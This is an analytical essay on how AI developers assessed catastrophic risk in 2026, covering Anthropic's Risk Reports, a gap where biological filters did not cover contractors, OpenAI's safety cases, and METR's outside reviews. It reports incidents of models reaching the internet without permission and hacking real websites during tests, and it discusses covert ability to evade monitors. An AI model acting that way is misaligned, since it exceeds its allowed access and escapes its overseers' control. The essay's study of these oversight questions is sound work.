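Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers in the threat model. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job testing its models at one of these vendors before April 2026.

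Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people wrote to the models on these platforms during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the testers. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have been useful for harm as well as for legitimate work.

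This is fairly good evidence that nobody exploited the gap on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about a single careful attacker, because reading the flagged transcripts can't show how many dangerous ones Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reason holds only if an attacker would need sustained help.

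### The assumption behind the February rating

Anthropic's February report, published while the gap was still open, rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". For the stronger models, this rating depended on the safeguards. The company now writes that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In effect, it had assumed that the filters covered every outsider who could talk to the models. It has since revised its rating for February up to "low".

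The February report recorded doubts about the attackers and the tests, but none about the contractors. If someone had written down the assumption that the filters run on every conversation with a person outside the company, they could have checked it in an afternoon by sending a test message through each platform.

A gap in coverage can matter more than the quality of the filters. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of dangerous requests wherever it runs, but one attacker in ten finds a route where it doesn't run. About 11% of the attackers' requests then get through (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1). Reducing the filter's 1% to 0.1% lowers this only to about 10%. A company will learn very little about such gaps by testing its filters against jailbreaks.

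A second failure involved the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors had been using its models for unassigned work. A few had exploited a flaw to get a key that lets software use the models. This route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but learned about it only because of the tip.

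Anthropic concluded that other, similar gaps were now more likely to exist without its knowledge. If one such gap opened each year and stayed open for eleven months, an average of about 0.9 gaps would be open at any moment (1 × 11/12). One case is too little to estimate the rate reliably, but it justifies searching the other routes to the models for similar gaps.

### A rating raised because of uncertainty

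The August report also changed the rating for misbehaviour by AI models themselves. Anthropic called this threat sabotage in February and "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. The rating rose to "low", although the company thinks its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". It attributes the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations".

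| | Misalignment | Known weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Rating published in February | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible |
| Revised rating | Low | Low, as a correction to February's rating |
| What prompted the change | Incidents during cybersecurity tests | The discovery that the filters had not covered contractors |
| What it affected | Confidence in the company's argument | An assumption on which the rating depended |

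*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review, points out that neither rating rose above "low". The incidents were new evidence about how far anyone should trust arguments of this kind, so The Next Web draws too sharp a distinction when it describes the change in the misalignment rating as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out how the argument works. Anthropic divides the risk into several types of misalignment and treats each as a product:

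risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Mowshowitz agrees that this is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the parts. Anthropic mostly describes them in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", so readers cannot multiply them.

He agrees with the higher rating, for a reason that does not depend on caution. One of Anthropic's eight main claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". The overall risk cannot be lower than one of its parts, so it could not be rated "very low".

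Another of the eight claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe and argues that it has dealt with each. Mowshowitz objects that the pathways the company has thought of are not representative of the ones it hasn't. The contractors illustrate the same problem, since no pathway in the February report included them. Mowshowitz also doubts that the company would notice a problem. In one set of tests, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

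Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it to review the draft. The model reported that the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The rating of "low" does not show this disagreement, and readers would learn more if they knew what each side thought would settle it.

### Safety cases and release reviews at OpenAI

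In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal cyber test. The company also began rewriting its safety framework.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier model's training run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

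OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These changes followed a further pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

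OpenAI organises this account by the stages of a model's life. During research, the main concern is containing the model. Once staff use it, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. Misuse by outsiders appears in a heading only at the last stage, external release, alongside misalignment.

This order helps threat modelling because different people have access to a model at each stage. A safety case for internal use might assume that every user is a known employee, and the release review is a natural time to notice that this will soon be false. But Anthropic's contractors would be hard to place in such a scheme, since they were neither staff nor ordinary customers. A stage-by-stage review could miss them unless someone also lists everyone with access.

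### What a stated doubt can change

The best reason to state uncertainty is that it helps a company decide what to measure next. In the earlier example, the developer spends $20 million on safeguards although there is a 90% chance that the model doesn't need them. A perfect test of whether the model has crossed the threshold would save that money nine times out of ten, so it would be worth up to $18 million. If the developer had only labeled the model "dangerous", it would have no reason to pay for the test.

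The first claim in Anthropic's misalignment argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to misbehave without the company's monitors noticing. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic admits many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Better tests of covert behaviour would therefore be more useful than more evidence for the claims that depend on this first claim. Anthropic also reports that its clearest evaluations of automated research no longer show improvements between models, so it needs harder ones.

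A stated doubt can also show when to revisit a decision. In its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic promised to keep checking whether the report's key points still held. According to Mowshowitz's essay on the scaling policy, Anthropic's Risk Reports appear every three to six months and aim mainly to be fully candid about the overall risk. A regular schedule helps with recorded doubts, but it did not help with the contractors, because nobody writing the first report had thought of them.

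Other developers can also benefit when a company publishes its doubts. Anthropic says it discloses its failures partly so that other companies will check for the same gaps. A competitor that reads about the internal setting can look for a similar one in its own systems, which it could not do if Anthropic had written only that "safeguards may have limitations". Mowshowitz was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first, but changed his mind because the August report contained a lot of alarming information that the company did not have to publish.

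### The cost to people who mean no harm

Precaution also has downsides, and most of them affect people with no interest in weapons. Suppose that one in every 100,000 conversations about biology is dangerous, and that a filter blocks 99% of the dangerous ones and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. In 10 million conversations, even this accurate filter would block 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, or about 100 harmless conversations for each dangerous one.

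Blocking some legitimate users may still be justified if a single attack could kill thousands of people, but some of those users will be working on vaccines. The conflict is even more direct in cybersecurity, because to repair a flaw, a defender often has to find it the same way an attacker would.

The harm from refusing legitimate users is also harder to see than the harm from misuse. A biologist who gets a refusal may just give up or use another company's model, and the refusal won't appear in any incident report. A company that carefully records its doubts about attackers but learns about refusals only from complaints will tend to overestimate the value of another filter. Anthropic has loosened safeguards at least once, when it relaxed those for biology on one of its public models in 2026.

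Companies can reduce the burden of a stricter policy by exempting trusted users, but each exemption creates a way around the policy that someone has to track. The contractors got past the restrictions because of a setting intended for Anthropic's own staff. A stricter policy for the public is less useful if the list of exemptions is out of date.

### Doubts that fit any decision

If a threat model records uncertainty vaguely enough, it can support either adding safeguards or releasing the model, and nobody can show afterwards that the choice was wrong. Given the same evidence, a cautious company will say it cannot rule out that the model is dangerous and add safeguards, while a company in a hurry will say it has no proof that the model is dangerous and release it.

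Thresholds are supposed to prevent this, but companies can change them. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. In 2026 the company changed it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic writes that its models may give these attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. It would have been much harder to say that the models fell short of the old one.

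The change has reasonable grounds, since whether a model can replace an expert is somewhat easier to test than whether it gives "significant" help. Mowshowitz accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model could help a well-funded team in many small ways without replacing any of its members.

More broadly, he complains that he no longer takes developers' thresholds literally. He expects a company to rewrite a threshold or otherwise get around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if the threshold had been crossed if a model falls short but is obviously risky. He credits Anthropic and OpenAI with what seem to have been good release decisions so far. He would still prefer them to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because a commitment is meant to hold when the company would rather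 make an exception.

Mowshowitz also concedes that if a company can never relax a rule, it will never write a strict one. That is a strong reason to allow changes, but a company that revises a threshold while a model is approaching it does so when it has the most to gain from a lenient answer. It could reduce this problem by deciding, before the test results arrive, which results would justify a change.

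The same approach would help with doubts about a single model. For instance, a developer could write that it will keep the filters on because it cannot yet tell whether novices would succeed at a particular step. It could add that it will run a trial by March and loosen the filters if fewer than a stated number succeed. If March passes without a trial, outsiders will at least know that the developer is no longer following its plan.

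## Outside review, legal duties and what stays secret

Outsiders can notice when a developer breaks a published promise, but they need to see some of the evidence to judge the analysis behind it. A few organisations now review developers' risk assessments, and laws in California and the European Union require companies to produce them. However, the details a reviewer most needs may also help an attacker or a rival company.

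### What METR checked

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers one part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, its "very low" rating for catastrophic risk from automated research. METR completed the review in May 2026. For each main claim, METR considered whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether Anthropic had been fair about how strong the evidence was. It then recorded separately whether it agreed with the claim.

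It is useful to judge a conclusion separately from the argument for it, because the conclusion can be right even when the argument is poor. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish that. It relied instead on its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

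METR graded each problem as minor, significant or critical, and found none that was critical. It uses "critical" only for a problem that would make it disagree with the main conclusion. METR adds that without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have used that grade. The grades therefore partly reflect what people had learned since February, which makes them a poor guide to how good the argument was when Anthropic published it.

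### Sixteen answers to a survey

For this rating, Anthropic had relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low.

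METR also thought the wording might push people towards reassuring answers. The title named the safety level at stake, and the table containing the key question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR's earlier controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work.

Five of the 16 at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on anyone. But following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey even without such pressure. If staff misread the question equally often in both directions, the company will correct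 only the mistakes that overstate the model's ability.

One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true. But the company counted a missing answer as a "no" when it wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after a follow-up, and one did not answer. A single answer hardly changes the overall estimate, but readers of the public documents could not have found the error, which METR learned of from private correspondence.

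### The missing pathway

Anthropic argued that the risk was low for now because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR objected that AI could speed up research dramatically well before that point. AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose what to study. If those tasks take up nine-tenths of a project and AI makes them almost instantaneous, the same staff could finish up to ten times as many projects, given enough computing power. Because people would still do part of the research, a test designed to rule out full automation would miss this speed-up.

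METR also wanted Anthropic to justify treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. Anthropic had chosen AI research because it understands that field best. METR thought the choice was probably right, but that readers needed some evidence that AI would not automate part of weapons research first. It suggested comparing models with human experts in several fields.

The main evidence of Anthropic's response is the changes METR expected it to make. On 27 April METR sent the company two versions of its review. The second dropped two objections because METR expected Anthropic to make the missing answer clear and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. METR told readers to refer to the first version, which covers Anthropic's report as METR received it. METR's objections to the survey's coarse answers and to the omitted pathway appear in both versions.

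Some of these problems are much easier to fix than others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes poor implementation of agreed methods from a lack of scientific consensus about what to do. The survey's answer choices are a problem of the first kind, and METR suggests adding a choice such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage. Nobody knows whether staff can judge how close a model is to replacing a colleague, and a better questionnaire won't settle that. METR therefore recommends other indicators too, such as how efficiently developers' algorithms use computing power.

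The review was also slow compared with the pace of new models. METR began work on 6 March. By the time it finished, Anthropic had described a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review does not cover.

### Later reviews

METR next reviewed Anthropic's August report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk in July had been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, which the next model may not share, and much less on the company's safeguards and training.

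In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) returned to automated research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three of its reviews, but reporting only that agreement would leave out most of what they contain.

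Reviewers have given less attention to weapons. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team needs to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. A group of outside reviewers who saw only the public evidence thought this was probably right, but noted that the conclusion depended heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

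The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had understated what the model could do. They estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources of the model. The model's text allowance would have cost about $50 at the public price of its sister model. What an attacker could afford matters more than the comparison with people, and a team that could fund a weapons programme could spend far more than $50 on a hard problem. The reviewers wanted to see how the score changes with a larger allowance.

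The reviewers' most serious concern was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks before release, though it had arranged one for automated research. The *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1* (METR, 2026) says that METR had ten working days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. METR described its assessment as preliminary, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. The reviewers thought the weapons conclusion needed at least as much outside checking because so much of it rested on opinion.

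Outside review still depends largely on whether someone at the company wants it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of a Risk Report. When Mowshowitz wrote about the August report, the Trust had not requested one, and he thought it should next time.

### SaferAI's grades

METR compares a conclusion with the evidence for it. SaferAI has graded what companies promise to do, which is easier to compare across companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Risk modelling falls under risk identification, where a company is supposed to explain how it classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.

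| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the companies' best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The last column combines the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. For example, if one company scored 80% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 10% and 60%, they would average 45% and 35%, but a company that matched the better score on each would average 70%. The actual combined score is 54%, so a company could score three times the median by adopting practices that other companies already use.

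Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75% and Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25% each.

The grades show whether a company has written down a commitment. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess the commitment's quality, and that a company's practice may differs from its documents. A developer could therefore score badly because it keeps careful threat modelling private, or score well by describing an excellent process it never follows. SaferAI has a stake in risk modelling. The scores date from December 2025, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have published new frameworks since.

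### What the law requires

These documents now have legal force in the EU and California. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework, and it covers models they use only internally.

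The Code is more specific about what a threat model should contain. Its signatories agree to develop scenarios for each systemic risk, model how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity. In a report on each AI model, they must explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use it. They must also justify accepting the remaining risk and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. The full report goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

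California's SB 53 relies more on publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't prescribe a format for describing scenarios or uncertainty, so a developer could comply with a few paragraphs of prose.

The EU's duties for these models began in August 2025, and under the AI Act as adopted, the European Commission could start fining their providers in August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

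In May 2026 OpenAI addressed both laws with a single document, its Frontier Governance Framework. It serves as the required framework in California and as the public summary of a separate framework in the EU. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and from loss of control, but it publishes none of these estimates in the document. It is still working out an approach for harmful manipulation, such as election interference.

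OpenAI has committed to decide at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, to reassess the framework once a year, and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. It also treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound, since a model may be able to do more than the tests show.

The section on outside experts is much looser. OpenAI "may solicit" their input, and takes their recommendations into account "as available and appropriate". Stelling and colleagues had criticised this kind of wording in earlier frameworks because nobody can tell whether a company has kept such a promise. California's fine may encourage such wording, because vague promises are hard to violate.

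### Detail that helps both sides

Suppose the online shop publishes the warning that "criminals may impersonate our bank". This tells criminals nothing new, but it also gives a security tester little to check. If the shop adds that its night staff will reset the operator's password for anyone who phones, the tester can check whether that is true, but criminals also learn a method they can use immediately. The shop can change the rule before it publishes, whereas an AI developer that identifies a workable step towards a biological weapon usually cannot make the step stop working.

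Companies also keep secrets for reasons unrelated to attackers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This may be a good reason, since helping rivals move faster could increase the risk. But a company protecting its commercial lead would do the same, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

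Developers have used three main ways to let outsiders check their work without publishing everything:

| Approach | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General public scenarios | Whether an actor, target or type of harm is missing | Nobody outside can test the steps or the estimates |
| A public document with redactions | The remaining argument, and roughly where something is missing | The company chooses the cuts, and readers can't judge how much they matter |
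| Confidential access for reviewers | The evidence itself, if the company supplies all of it | The public has to trust a few reviewers, who depend on the company for access |

Meta's published scenarios are of the first kind. An outsider could point out that they omit a type of attacker, but might not be able to tell whether the private analysis was thorough, because a superficial one could produce the same public paragraph. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 had a similar problem when they suspected that one test was too weak but could not be certain without more information.

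Redactions are more informative when the company explains what it cut. SB 53 allows developers to remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns permit. An entry that reads only "redacted", like the one in Anthropic's list of ways to get a model's help with known weapons, gives neither. Readers can't tell whether it hides a minor variation on the other seven entries or the most dangerous route.

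A reviewer who has seen the unredacted report can tell readers whether the visible evidence is a fair sample without revealing anything dangerous. In March 2026, while reviewing an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2026) read five passages missing from the public version and assessed the company's decisions to remove them. For a pilot study of four developers, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. For the assessment of Anthropic's research, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

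The redacted material is sometimes unfavourable to Anthropic. In the October review, examples withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### What reviewers may see and publish

Confidential access gives the most thorough check, but its value depends on the terms. Anthropic had the right to redact the May and October reviews or veto their publication, and it did neither. Even so, readers of a favourable review can't know whether the company would have allowed an unfavourable one, and they might never have heard about one it blocked.

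The terms have since improved. In mid-October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also provided hardware and office space, and it cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. For the November reviews, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material.

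Wider access makes a reviewer less likely to see only what the company chooses to show. A reviewer who works from a company's written answers can catch a contradiction or a badly designed survey, but will probably not catch a careful lie. With access to the internal systems, the reviewer could look for the original survey responses. METR did not have this access for the October review because it had agreed to the review before the new arrangement. It worked from Anthropic's internal Risk Report alone.

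Each reviewer with access also adds a way for secrets to leak. METR (2026) explains in a post on protecting confidential information that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. METR (2026) reports in *Update on Security at METR* that somebody stole a key for using public AI models in March 2026, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

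### Publishing the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) argues that after a confidential review, reviewers should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Companies mostly learn about one another's safety work from public documents, and scientists outside the industry have little else to go on. Publishing the evidence also lets people evaluate the reviewers, because a bare statement that a company's practices are adequate doesn't show whether the review was lenient or rigorous.

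Cotra is writing about loss of control over AI systems, where she thinks the science is too unsettled for anyone to rely on a reviewer's judgement alone. Much of her argument also applies to misuse, because researchers are far from agreeing on how much AI helps with weapons. Misuse differs in that evidence about a weapons pathway may itself be dangerous. Even for loss of control, she accepts that reviewers will have to work around redactions and cannot share everything.

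But many of the details that reviewers need would not help anyone make a weapon. METR's objections to the staff survey were about how many people answered, what choices they had, the page title and who received a follow-up message. The criticisms of the Mythos 5.1 assessment were largely about how many experts took part and how much the company spent on a test. A developer could publish its methods, sample sizes and unanswered questions in full while keeping the steps of the pathway confidential.

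People with the right access would still need to check whatever stays secret, and for some threats even the developer lacks that access. OpenAI writes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so it works with national security officials on how to assess that risk.
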